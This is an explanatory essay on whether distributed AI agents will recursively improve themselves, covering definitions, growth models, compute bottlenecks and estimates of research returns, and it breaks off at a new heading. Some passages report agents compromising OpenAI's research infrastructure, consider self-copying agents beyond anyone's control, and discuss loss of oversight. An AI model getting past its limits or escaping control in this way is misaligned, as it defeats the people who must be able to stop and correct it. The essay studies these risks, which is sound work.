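# Will distributed AI agents improve themselves recursively? Conditions, evidence and forecasts

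## What exactly is being forecast?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems improve AI systems, and each improvement increases their capacity to make the next. The idea dates back at least to the early 1960s. Fortune (2026) describes OpenAI as one of many AI companies now pursuing it, and OpenAI has set March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher.

Many AI agents, running at the same time, already do part of AI research, so the forecast concerns groups as much as single systems. The question is whether, and when, many agents spread over many machines and perhaps many owners will redesign themselves so that each gain speeds up the next.

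### Models, agents and harnesses

A large language model is a program that produces text, and its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called parameters. A company sets these numbers during training, which takes a great deal of computing power for a leading model. After training, the parameters usually stay fixed. The company can then load them onto as many machines as it can afford and run thousands of copies of the model, each on its own task. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of how AI might develop beyond human level, lists some advantages of digital systems, including that operators can back them up, pause them, speed them up, move them to better hardware, or copy an expert instance whenever they need another one.

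An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can take many steps towards a goal without a person prompting each one. To fix a bug, an agent might open the relevant files, edit the code, run the tests, read the error message and try again. The harness is the code, prompts, tools and memory around the model that turn it into an agent. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026) summarises this as "Agent = Model + Harness".

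Developers can change a harness without retraining the model. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* gives an example. The company found that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it neared its context limit, the most text it can take in at once. Engineers added context resets to the harness without changing the model. They warn that such fixes become outdated as models improve.

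An agent's harness is much easier to change than its model. An agent with permission to edit its own harness can do so in minutes on one machine, while a new model requires another training run. A report that an agent "improved itself" may therefore refer only to changes in the harness.

### Three arrangements

Distributed agents are many agents working at once, and the phrase covers some very different situations.

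The most familiar case is one company's own fleet of agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents' total running time had been below the human total. A company with such a fleet owns the models, the harnesses and the training process, and it can stop the agents. Genewein and colleagues point out that, at the extreme, the whole fleet could be copies of a single agent. These copies could exchange information so fast that one coordinator could in effect communicate with all of them.

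Agents can also belong to many owners. Firms and individuals run agents that buy services from one another, use one another's tools and build on shared code. Genewein and colleagues discuss "virtual agent economies", in which prices and auctions coordinate agents as a manager would in a company. Nobody would need to plan the improvement. One owner might publish a better tool, other owners' agents might adopt it, and one of those agents might then write the next tool. Owners who rent a model over the internet can improve only harnesses, tools and data, while those who download a model's parameters can also modify them.

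The remaining case is copies of agents running on computers where neither the developer nor any legitimate owner can stop them. This could happen if someone stole the parameters, someone released the agents on purpose, or an agent copied itself. These agents would have to obtain their own computing power, and they would start without a company's training clusters.

A forecast for one arrangement does not apply to the others, because the arrangements differ in what the agents can change, who pays for the computing, and whether one company, many owners or nobody can switch the agents off.

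### Good's argument

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument in 1965. If a machine far surpassed every human at every intellectual activity, it would also surpass them at designing machines. It could therefore design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

Good's argument does not require a single program that rewrites its own source code. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good had already supposed that machines would communicate so as to act together, probably in a hierarchy. If the communication were tight enough, he wrote, it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several".

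Genewein and colleagues use the "self" in self-improvement only to mean that the process feeds back into itself. They describe several ways this can happen. AI systems can write better code and designs for their successors, including chip designs. They can also produce data, such as proofs, software tools and worked solutions, which later systems reuse or train on. A group of agents can also divide its labour, which frees resources for the group to grow and specialise further. A human example is Einstein, who could not have derived general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food.

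How much this last route will add is unclear. In current groups of agents, the gains often come from working in parallel, with little real specialisation. The agents are also many copies with the same training, and Salvaggio (2026) argues in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that a loop without diverse inputs can amplify only the patterns it already has.

### Four things under one name

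People use the term "recursive self-improvement" inconsistently. The broadest definitions cover any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include almost every technology in history. At the narrow end, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that "we are not there yet".

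*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) sets the term aside and defines narrower ones. The table below follows those definitions and adds a first row for the ordinary use of AI as an aid.

| Term | Meaning | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistance | People use AI for parts of AI research and direct the work | Whether overall progress is any faster |
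| Full automation of research | AI can make technical improvements on its own at least equal to those of human researchers, at equal cost | Whether companies stop employing researchers, and whether progress keeps speeding up |
| Feedback loop | What a system produces today becomes an input to the system tomorrow | Whether the effect is strong or weak |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI is enough to keep AI progress speeding up, with no growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs | How long the acceleration lasts |

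These four are not successive stages. Feedback loops are old and common, and they can also fade. For example, a model might make its developers 20% faster at building the next model, which might add only another 10%, and the one after that might add 5%.

Full automation does not guarantee acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues argue that Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, because new ideas may become harder to find or the loop may run short of an input such as computing power. Acceleration could also begin before full automation, while people still choose the projects, because the definition holds the amount of human labour constant, not at zero. By their rough estimate of September 2026, the loops were getting stronger but were not yet strong enough to produce this acceleration.

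Cunningham and colleagues define an "intelligence explosion" strictly, as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. Certain equations have this property, but Genewein and colleagues note that in any real system, frictions typically slow growth long before that point. An acceleration that later levelled off could still be very large.

### Why the question belongs to catastrophic risk

Retellings of Good's 1965 argument often omit his condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", though Gizmodo's account includes it.

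Much of the present concern is about whether human oversight can keep pace, since checking takes human time. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase as of May 2026, and Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) calls the difference between what AI systems can do and what people can understand, monitor and interrupt the "capability-control gap". The idea is useful, but the gap can't yet be measured because neither quantity has an agreed scale. A widening gap also does not by itself show that control has failed.

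Agents have already got past their limits. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training and later restored it under tighter restrictions. OpenAI could do this because it owned the agents. No single owner could do the same for a whole network, and nobody could do it for copies outside anyone's control. Loss of control looked more remote at the start of the year. According to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*, the International AI Safety Report of February 2026 found that agents could not yet act alone for long enough to make it a real prospect, though that time was lengthening rapidly.

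Errors may also pass from one generation of models to the next. Today's models are occasionally misaligned, meaning they behave in ways their developers don't intend. Anthropic warns that if such models build their successors, these faults could become more frequent and less well understood until people lose control. It says the opposite is also possible, and that capable, well-aligned models could find safety methods that people have missed.

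Capability could also become concentrated. Anthropic imagines companies of 100 people doing the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, and mentions surveillance of whole populations as a possible use. It also notes that a developer who continued while others paused could take the lead. Good proposed avoiding rivalry between machines by having only one, under United Nations control.

*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2026) argues against the assumption, common in standard accounts of AI catastrophe, that self-improvement is the likely path to disaster. Good made a similar point in 1962, when he wrote that a selfish machine might not wish to design its own replacement. The objection applies best to agents acting on their own account, and less well to a company's fleet, where people assign the job of building the successor.

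### What makes it a forecast

A forecast needs a dated milestone, a probability, and a rule for deciding whether the milestone has arrived. Good gave a dated milestone in 1962, when he guessed that the explosion would come in 1978. By "explosive" he meant far faster than any science had developed before, but he did not say how to measure the speed. He gave a rough probability in 1965, when he judged an ultraintelligent machine "more probable than not", as Open Philanthropy (2016) records.

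OpenAI's recent targets show how much a result depends on the rule used to judge it. In autumn 2025 the company announced that it would have an automated "research intern" by September 2026, meaning a system that can take on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would keep a skilled researcher busy for a few days. The target had a date and a definition but no probability. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI declared the goal met, based on its own measurements. It also disclosed that over half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had involved at least one human intervention. Under a rule that allowed no interventions, the goal might not have been met.

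The next target is less precisely defined. Fortune describes the automated researcher planned for March 2028 as one that would choose its own research questions and need less human help or oversight when it runs experiments, but how much less is unclear. Regulators and safety researchers have no standard that forecasters could use, since the Institute for Security and Technology finds no agreed signals even for when self-improvement should trigger closer monitoring. Progress is harder still to judge outside the companies. A company has records of what its own agents did, but no single party has the records of a network with many owners, and somebody would have to find uncontrolled copies before judging their progress.

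Without an agreed rule, people can accept the same facts and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun. Two academics do so in ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). The article reports that Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic's model research and development, meaning it can complete most of a given task from a high-level prompt while people supervise. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says that a kind of recursive self-improvement has been going on for years, because developers use one generation of models to write code for the next. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, applies the term autonomous recursive self-improvement only to AI that designs its next version, and then the one after that. He thinks the work is getting closer to full autonomy but has not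 reached it.

Thickstun and Aguirre both accept that models help to build models, but they define recursive self-improvement differently. It started long ago by Thickstun's definition and has not started by Aguirre's. Aguirre is nevertheless the more alarmed of the two, and calls the prospect "extremely scary". If both were asked for the probability that recursive self-improvement will begin by 2028, they would be answering different questions.

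## When does self-improvement feed on itself?

Whichever definition we use, the forecast depends on whether one improvement makes the next one come sooner. Suppose an agent finds a way to train language models with 10% less computing power. The company saves money, but this may not lead to further improvements. Self-improvement feeds on itself only if the saving helps research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement.

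### One trip around the loop

An agent proposes a change, builds it, tests it, and keeps it if the test goes well. A successor then inherits the change and repeats the process as a better researcher. The loop can fail at any step.

An agent can propose useful improvements only if there are some left that it is able to find. Researchers can make each discovery only once, and they tend to make the easy ones first. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of easy gains AI research has already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it trains on.

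An agent needs resources as well as skill to build the change. For example, it needs processors to try a new training method, and somebody has to pay for them.

Testing depends on the evaluator, which is the test, metric or judge used to decide whether a proposed change is an improvement. An agent can check whether a program runs faster by timing it, but checking a new model design takes far more resources. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking takes few resources. The 10% saving might also appear in a small trial but not in a full-sized one. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn that small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scales, although researchers can already extrapolate from some very small ones.

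To keep the change, the company has to get it through review and into the systems in use. This can take longer than discovering the change, and human code review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic.

The change must then carry over to the successor. A better training method usually will, because the company can use it in the next training run. A harness fix may not carry over if it makes up for a habit of one model, as Anthropic's context resets did. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a roadmap for research on self-improving systems, argues that improvements can compound only if they are retained and reused across generations. It adds that gains over a few generations do not imply sustained acceleration.

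Finally, the successor has to be better at research. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that changing one component doesn't necessarily improve a system's general research ability. A useful test is "recursive gain", which *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines as the successor's ability to make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. The 10% saving passes this test if the company uses the spare computing power to train a more capable model or run more research agents, but not if it simply spends less on computing.

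Losses compound from step to step. If half of the promising changes pass the test, half of those get through review, and half of those still help the next model, only one in eight contributes to the next round.

The time each loop takes also varies widely. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) puts it at seconds for redesigning a harness, months for improving the main training run, and decades for replacing the machines that print advanced chips. The shortest loops change only a small part of what makes a good researcher, so Ord expects an agent that keeps redesigning the harness around an unchanged model to run out of improvements quickly.

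### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones published a model of technological progress in 1995 that many researchers now apply to AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, writes its central equation in this form:

growth rate of A = θ · R^λ · A^(−β)

Here A is software efficiency, meaning how much AI work a company gets from a given amount of computing power. R is research input, and θ is a constant.

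The exponent λ measures the parallel penalty. If λ is 0.6, ten times as many researchers working at once get about four times as much done, because they duplicate some of one another's work and have to coordinate. Groups of AI agents may have a different λ from groups of people. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same research input produces half the growth rate once efficiency has quadrupled.

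With a constant number of human researchers, R stays the same while A^(−β) shrinks, so growth slows down. Now let AI agents do all the research on a constant stock of computers. When A doubles, the company can run twice as many agents, so R rises in proportion to A. Substituting A for R gives:

growth rate of A = c · A^(λ−β)

where c is another constant. The growth rate rises with A only if λ is greater than β, or in other words if r = λ/β exceeds 1.

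The returns to research, r, is the number of doublings of software efficiency gained from each doubling of cumulative research input. If r is 1.2, doubling the input yields 1.2 doublings of efficiency. Because efficiency now determines the number of researchers, their number grows by more than the input did, and the next doubling takes less time. If r is 0.8, the number of researchers grows by less than the input did, so each doubling takes longer than the last and growth slows. If r is exactly 1, growth continues at a constant rate.

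The step from A to R is less certain than the algebra. Chan and colleagues find it straightforward if A measures how efficiently models run, since more efficient models allow more agents to run. If A measures how efficiently companies can train models, a higher A brings more capable agents rather than more agents. The equation then needs an assumption about how many ordinary researchers one better researcher is worth, and Chan and colleagues concede that theirs is questionable. Ord notes that the version based on running efficiency describes an explosion of labour, not of intelligence. It may be a lower bound, since the agents could also work on making themselves smarter.

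Research also takes computing power for experiments. One way to include this is to let R = L^α · K^(1−α), where L is labour, K is computing power for experiments, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how much research depends on labour. If K stays constant and L rises in proportion to A, then R rises only as A^α. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(αλ−β), and growth speeds up only if αλ/β exceeds 1.

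### A worked example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 and α = 0.5. If experiments are not limited, the loop sustains itself because r is 1.2, which is above 1. If computing power for experiments stays constant, the loop fades because αλ/β is only 0.6.

The table shows how long successive doublings of efficiency would take if the first took 12 months in every case. The last column gives the result for a constant number of human researchers without AI.

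| Doubling | Agents do all research, no limit on experiments | Agents do all research, constant computing power for experiments | Constant number of human researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 11 months | 14 months | 17 months |
| 5th | 9 months | 21 months | 48 months |
| 10th | 6 months | 42 months | 272 months |
| All ten together | 7.5 years | 20 years | 75 years |

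Agents do all the research in both middle columns, so full automation cannot explain why one loop speeds up and the other slows down. Even the loop that slows down reaches ten doublings in 20 years instead of 75.

The formula for R applies when labour can make up for scarce computing power to a moderate extent. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) analyses two other cases. If extra labour can easily replace experiments, the limit on computing power stops mattering and the condition returns to r > 1. If labour and experiments are strong complements, so that plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of the other, acceleration requires ideas to become easier to find as research advances. A constant human workforce could then also produce an explosion, so automation would not be the deciding factor.

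In the self-sustaining column, the doublings shorten so steadily that infinitely many would fit into about 15 years, making efficiency infinite. Ord shows that this result depends on treating improvement as continuous. Real systems improve in rounds, and if no round can be shorter than some minimum, efficiency cannot become infinite in finite time, however large the gain per round. Large training runs can currently take three months or more. Ord considers it plausible that growth will speed up as agents shorten the rounds, settle at a fast but steady rate, and finally level off, in which case r > 1 describes only a period of acceleration.

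### From one loop to several

The growth equation assumes that λ and β are constant. Cunningham and colleagues drop that assumption and build a sequence of models from elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. The strength of a feedback loop is the product of the elasticities along it.

The argument depends mainly on two quantities. The first, s, is the effect of existing algorithms on the pace of discovery (the amount of improvement per year), excluding AI's help. The second, c, is the strength of the core loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. In the worked example, s is 0.5, and c is 0.6 when experiments are unlimited, for a total of 1.1. Holding computing power for experiments constant lowers c to 0.3 and the total to 0.8.

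| Model | What it includes | Condition for self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Jones model | Human researchers build on existing algorithms | s > 1 |
| Baseline | AI also helps to improve algorithms | s + c > 1 |
| Bottlenecks | Progress also needs people, data and several kinds of computing power | s + c > 1, but c may fall as any of these runs short |
| Narrow and broad capabilities | Only skills useful for AI research feed back | s + c > 1, with c counting only those skills |
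| Growth spurts | AI improves some algorithms and not others | s + c > 1 after adjusting for how much those algorithms still matter |
| Economic loops | Output pays for more computing power and data | c/(1 − s) plus the economic loops > 1 |
| Inference efficiency | AI also makes models cheaper to run, which allows more AI research | c/(1 − s) plus the inference loop > 1 |

In the Jones model, acceleration requires s alone to exceed 1. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, s has been well below 1, which is why steady progress there has taken ever more research effort. Acceleration is easier in the baseline model, because c can make up for a shortfall in s.

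The condition is the same in the bottleneck model, but c can change. Agents might write excellent code and still lack research taste, the skill of choosing worthwhile problems and experiments. Human judgement would then become scarcer as the agents multiplied, and each gain in AI capability would add less. An acceleration could therefore start and later stop.

Algorithmic progress could also accelerate without much effect on anything else. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow skills that feed back into AI research from the broad ones that matter to the economy. For the broad skills to accelerate too, algorithmic gains must keep carrying over to them strongly enough. A lack of data on practical work, for instance, could weaken this effect.

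The growth-spurt model rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing power in training, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the computing power needed for that process to zero, total efficiency would only double. A process can also be close to its own limit. For example, a program that already uses a processor at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as fast.

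In an economic loop, more capable AI raises output, the output pays for computing power and data, and these make AI more capable again. If this loop were strong enough, it could accelerate progress even if AI did not itself improve algorithms, although Cunningham and colleagues expect it to work more slowly. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) develops the general theory. In its simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. Ord's objection to literal infinities applies here too, but the simulation shows how much small contributions from other sectors can add.

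The inference model divides software efficiency gains into those that reduce the compute needed to train AI models and those that reduce the compute needed to run them. When models take less compute to run, more agents can work on both kinds of improvement. This feedback loop adds to the core loop, so the total could exceed 1 even when the core loop alone is below 1.

In a note published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, two of the paper's authors say the most uncertain link in these models is how much a gain in AI capabilities raises the rate of algorithmic progress, which is part of c. They list several ways an acceleration might fade but do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

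### Automation without acceleration, and the reverse

Full automation can produce a large jump without a lasting acceleration. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading developer's computing power could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands.

If automation suddenly multiplied research labour by 1,000 in the worked example's fading loop, efficiency would at first grow about eight times as fast as before. Growth would then slow, returning to its old rate after about 15 further doublings of efficiency. This loop does not meet the definition of self-sustaining acceleration, but people living through it might not realise that for a long time.

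Tadepalli models the reverse case, in which research accelerates without full automation. The standard equation treats research labour as a single quantity, so it would predict that enough first-year computer science students could produce better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. To address this weakness, Tadepalli's model divides research into tasks. AI can do a growing share of them but never all, and people do the rest.

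Acceleration in this model requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough. Capability must keep quickly shrinking the share of tasks only people can do, or those tasks eventually hold everything back. Efficiency must improve so that the same computers do more work on the tasks AI has taken over. Otherwise, the company spreads the same computing power ever more thinly as AI takes on more tasks.

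A simplified case shows why people don't have to drop out of the work entirely. Suppose every task is essential and people are the only limit on speed. If AI can do 90% of the work, researchers can concentrate on the remaining tenth and the project can go ten times as fast. At 95%, the project can go 20 times as fast. Each halving of the human share doubles the maximum speed, so how fast the share shrinks matters more than whether it ever reaches zero. In Tadepalli's calibration, efficiency is the more likely of the two to fall short.

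### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by its reproduction number, the average number of people whom each infected person infects. Above 1 the outbreak grows, and below 1 it dies out. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar number for AI research. It concerns a small extra gain in research capability, and whether the effect of that gain grows or shrinks from one development cycle to the next:

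reproduction number = χ · a / σ

The recursive gain, a, is how much a small increase in capability could raise research productivity if nothing got in the way. The operational closure, χ, is the fraction of that benefit that remains after evaluation, integration, training and deployment. The hardening rate, σ, is how much harder the same increase in capability makes further progress.

Suppose an improvement could make later research 6% more productive, but only half of that benefit survives, and further progress becomes 2% harder. The reproduction number is 3% divided by 2%, or 1.5. If only a quarter of the benefit survived, it would be 0.75, even though the AI was equally capable. A company could therefore cross the threshold by improving its review and testing, and a highly autonomous system could stay below it because its work kept failing evaluation. Closure can also be high with a good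 deal of human involvement, provided people check and adopt the results efficiently.

The reproduction number is closely related to r. When efficiency is measured on a logarithmic scale, the growth equation has a hardening rate of β and a surviving gain of λ, so its reproduction number is λ/β. Burtsev's model also includes the losses between discovery and use, the delay before an improvement leads to better research, and the effects of several organisations on one another.

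Burtsev argues that a system can cross the threshold before any speed-up is visible. Just above the threshold of 1, extra gains grow very slowly. Even with an r of 1.2, the second doubling in the worked example took only about three weeks less than the first, a difference that ordinary measurement error could hide. Growth is slower still when improvements take time to return. With a six-month delay and a reproduction number of 1.5, the effect of an extra gain takes at least about ten months to double, however much effort the company adds. In the simplest version of the model, the acceleration does begin at the threshold, so the claim is about when observers can detect it.

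Fast progress can also occur below the threshold. More staff, money or chips speed up research, but in Burtsev's basic model they strengthen the feedback and bring on harder problems in the same proportion, so the ratio between the two stays the same. In one simulation the reproduction number never reaches 1, but the feedback still shortens the time to artificial general intelligence (broad competence across a chosen set of tasks) from 24 years to about 21, and the time to a much more capable system from 96 years to 74. Burtsev chose the values to illustrate the mechanism, so these times are not forecasts. Ord makes the same point with a steady tenfold speed-up, which would deliver a decade of progress every year without accelerating further.

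The steepness of a capability curve is therefore weak evidence about whether the loop sustains itself. Burtsev proposes checking whether gains in research capability contribute more to the next gain with each development cycle. Ord adds that returns over a limited period cannot show how an explosion would end, because the relationship may change later.

The model also applies to agents with many owners. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and each also receives half a unit of improvement for every unit the other makes. If both improve by one unit, each gets 0.7 from its own work and 0.5 from the other's in the next cycle, so the network's number is 1.2. The loop is self-sustaining, but neither company would see that if it counted only its own contribution. In practice, whether companies can sustain each other's improvement this way depends on how many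 improvements work outside the organisation that made them. Burtsev assumes the rates of transfer and does not estimate them.

A reproduction number above 1 need not last. In Burtsev's main simulations, research becomes harder without limit as capability nears the frontier of the current approach, so the number eventually falls back below 1. The capability gained by then remains. A new model architecture or training method could move the frontier outwards and start another period of growth.

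## Could scarce computing power or harder ideas stop the loop?

Whether the loop can sustain itself depends on quantities that nobody has measured well, including the returns to research (r) and how far extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. Even when experiments are plentiful, r must exceed 1 for the loop to speed up. Published estimates of each quantity fall on both sides of its threshold.

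### Can more thinking replace experiments?

Suppose agents give a company 1,000 times as much research labour, but the company still has the same number of processors for experiments. The agents could plan each experiment more carefully, drop the weak ones and learn more from the results. At some point they might still have to wait for a free processor.

Economists describe this trade-off with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which a company changes the ratio between two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. A high value means the company can easily use one in place of the other. At zero, more of one input is useless without more of the other, just as extra bicycle wheels are useless without more frames.

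Adding labour can raise research effort only up to a ceiling if the elasticity is below 1, but without limit if it is 1 or above. The table gives illustrative values for constant computing power, assuming that labour and experiments contribute equally at the start. It leaves out the parallel penalty and the growing difficulty of ideas.

| Elasticity | Research effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
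|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2× | 2× |
| 0.89 | 2.9× | 16× | 325× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 32× | No ceiling |
| 2.58 | 4.6× | 330× | No ceiling |

The ceiling can therefore be low or high, depending on the elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.5, the bottleneck would stop the loop almost immediately, but at 0.89 it would do so only after a very large speed-up.

### Evidence from four AI companies

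*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* estimates this elasticity using data on OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Whitfill and Wu combined headcounts, wages, processor rental prices and estimates of the computing power used for research into 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They then looked at how computing power per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of computing.

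In their baseline model, which uses raw computing power, the estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and computing is 2.58, so the two are strong substitutes. Their frontier-experiments model instead uses the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and the estimate is −0.10. The theory rules out negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make labour and experiments perfect complements.

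The two models lead to different interpretations of the same purchases. In one, the relevant price is that of computing, which became much cheaper relative to wages. Companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose, as happens when one input can replace another. In the other, the relevant price is that of a single frontier-sized experiment, which rose faster than wages because the largest models grew. By that measure, companies spent a growing share of their money on something that was becoming more expensive, which suggests that they could not do without it.

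The data are weakest where the models disagree. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always one third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. An analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, found that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. The definitions may differ, but that is a ratio of nine to one rather than one to three. An incorrect ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, because the method relies on changes over time.

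The baseline result is also less secure than it looks. The estimate stays between about 1.5 and 2.8 in most checks but falls to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate computing prices differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, although 0.89 is below the threshold of 1, which is within its margin of error. They don't choose between the models. The baseline has better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of training runs should not have changed the answer.

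In a later paper, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare the results. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

### Do the largest experiments set the pace?

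The argument for a bottleneck is that some techniques work in small models but fail in large ones. If researchers can trust only tests near full scale, those tests become more expensive as models grow. Better algorithms don't help, because they make experiments and final training runs equally more efficient. A company can still afford only the same number of frontier-sized tests, however many agents it has to run them. Tadepalli acknowledges that experiments could slow progress this way, but leaves the bottleneck out of the model of partial automation.

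One reply is that researchers can learn from small experiments. If results from tests one-thousandth of the full size carried over reliably, a company could run 1,000 of them with the computing power needed for one full-size test. However, Whitfill and Wu show that a constant advantage like this does not change the conditions for an explosion. It speeds up research, but the bottleneck returns unless agents keep getting better at extrapolating from small experiments to large ones.

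Tests that need less computing power could also help. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that AI research has many measures of progress that agents can check, such as how well a model predicts text it did not see in training or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Cindy Wu, one of the critics he answers, objects that most of the work is defining a measure that a system can't game. Patel replies that real breakthroughs tend to be general. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it also proved good at generating images. But the example does not show that researchers can predict, with little computing power, which small gains will survive at full scale.

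Agents might also choose better experiments. Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, and Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview did better in 64% of cases in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. But the gain from better choices is limited. If one experiment in ten is now useful, perfect choices would make research at most ten times as productive on the same processors, and the company could make that gain only once.

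### How fast do ideas get harder to find?

During steady progress, r equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. Cunningham and colleagues take both to be threefold a year, which makes r almost exactly 1. For research input, they rely on estimates that staff at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year and that the world's stock of AI chips grew 3.3-fold.

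The threefold gain in efficiency comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024). Other estimates come from *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025), *Forecasting AI time horizon under compute slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) and *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Ho, 2026). Genewein and colleagues report the figure from the Rosetta Stone paper, and Cunningham and colleagues report the others. The table converts each estimate into a value of r, assuming that research input triples every year.

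| Original estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 1.5× | 0.4 | 42% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, frontier models | 2.5× | 0.8 | 18% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.0 | 15% |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3.5× | 1.1 | 13% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 1.6 | 9% |
| Ho, 2026 | 10× | 2.1 | 7% |

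The last column extends a calculation by Cunningham and colleagues. They measure AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. They find that when r is 1, acceleration sustains itself if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. A higher r lowers this requirement.

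They estimate the actual gain at 9% per point. This is based on Anthropic, whose models gained 16 points from February 2025, when the company launched its coding agent, and whose staff then reported working four times as fast with AI. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. A 9% gain is below the requirement in the first four rows, about equal to it in the fifth and above it in the last. The loop would therefore already be sustaining itself if both the highest estimate of algorithmic progress and the staff's reports were correct. With a twofold speed-up, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, the gain is only about 4% per point, which is too low in every row.

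The estimates of r also cover different things. The figures of 2.5-fold and below, and the 2024 threefold figure, concern pre-training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, while the 3.5-fold and tenfold figures cover the whole training process. Research input is uncertain too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If such agents made up a tenth of research spending and their use grew 100-fold in a year, while other research inputs tripled, the threefold estimate would imply an r of about 0.8 instead of 1. But efficiency may also have grown faster since 2024, when the threefold estimate was made.

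Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly, so they usually estimate how much larger training runs should have improved models and attribute the rest of the improvement to algorithms. This method works only if a better algorithm helps equally at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues found much faster progress at large scale, so some of the apparent algorithmic progress may have depended on training runs getting larger.

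Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which algorithms help only up to the level that training computing can support. Doubling the quality of the algorithms might then double capability once, but doubling it again would add nothing until the company bought more processors. If reality resembled this model, past values of r would greatly overstate what agents could achieve on constant hardware. But companies may have developed algorithms for large runs because they expected to have the computing power for them. Agents limited to constant hardware might look for different algorithms. The historical record doesn't resolve this, because leading companies were increasing their computing power throughout.

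Patel describes a study of public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026, which found that data explained more of the progress in pre-training than model architecture did. The main data improvements were better filtering and better synthetic data, which machine-learning researchers can work on without expertise in other fields. Cunningham and colleagues expect filtering to give a one-time boost, while AI could keep helping to produce data for later stages of training.

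### Naam's argument

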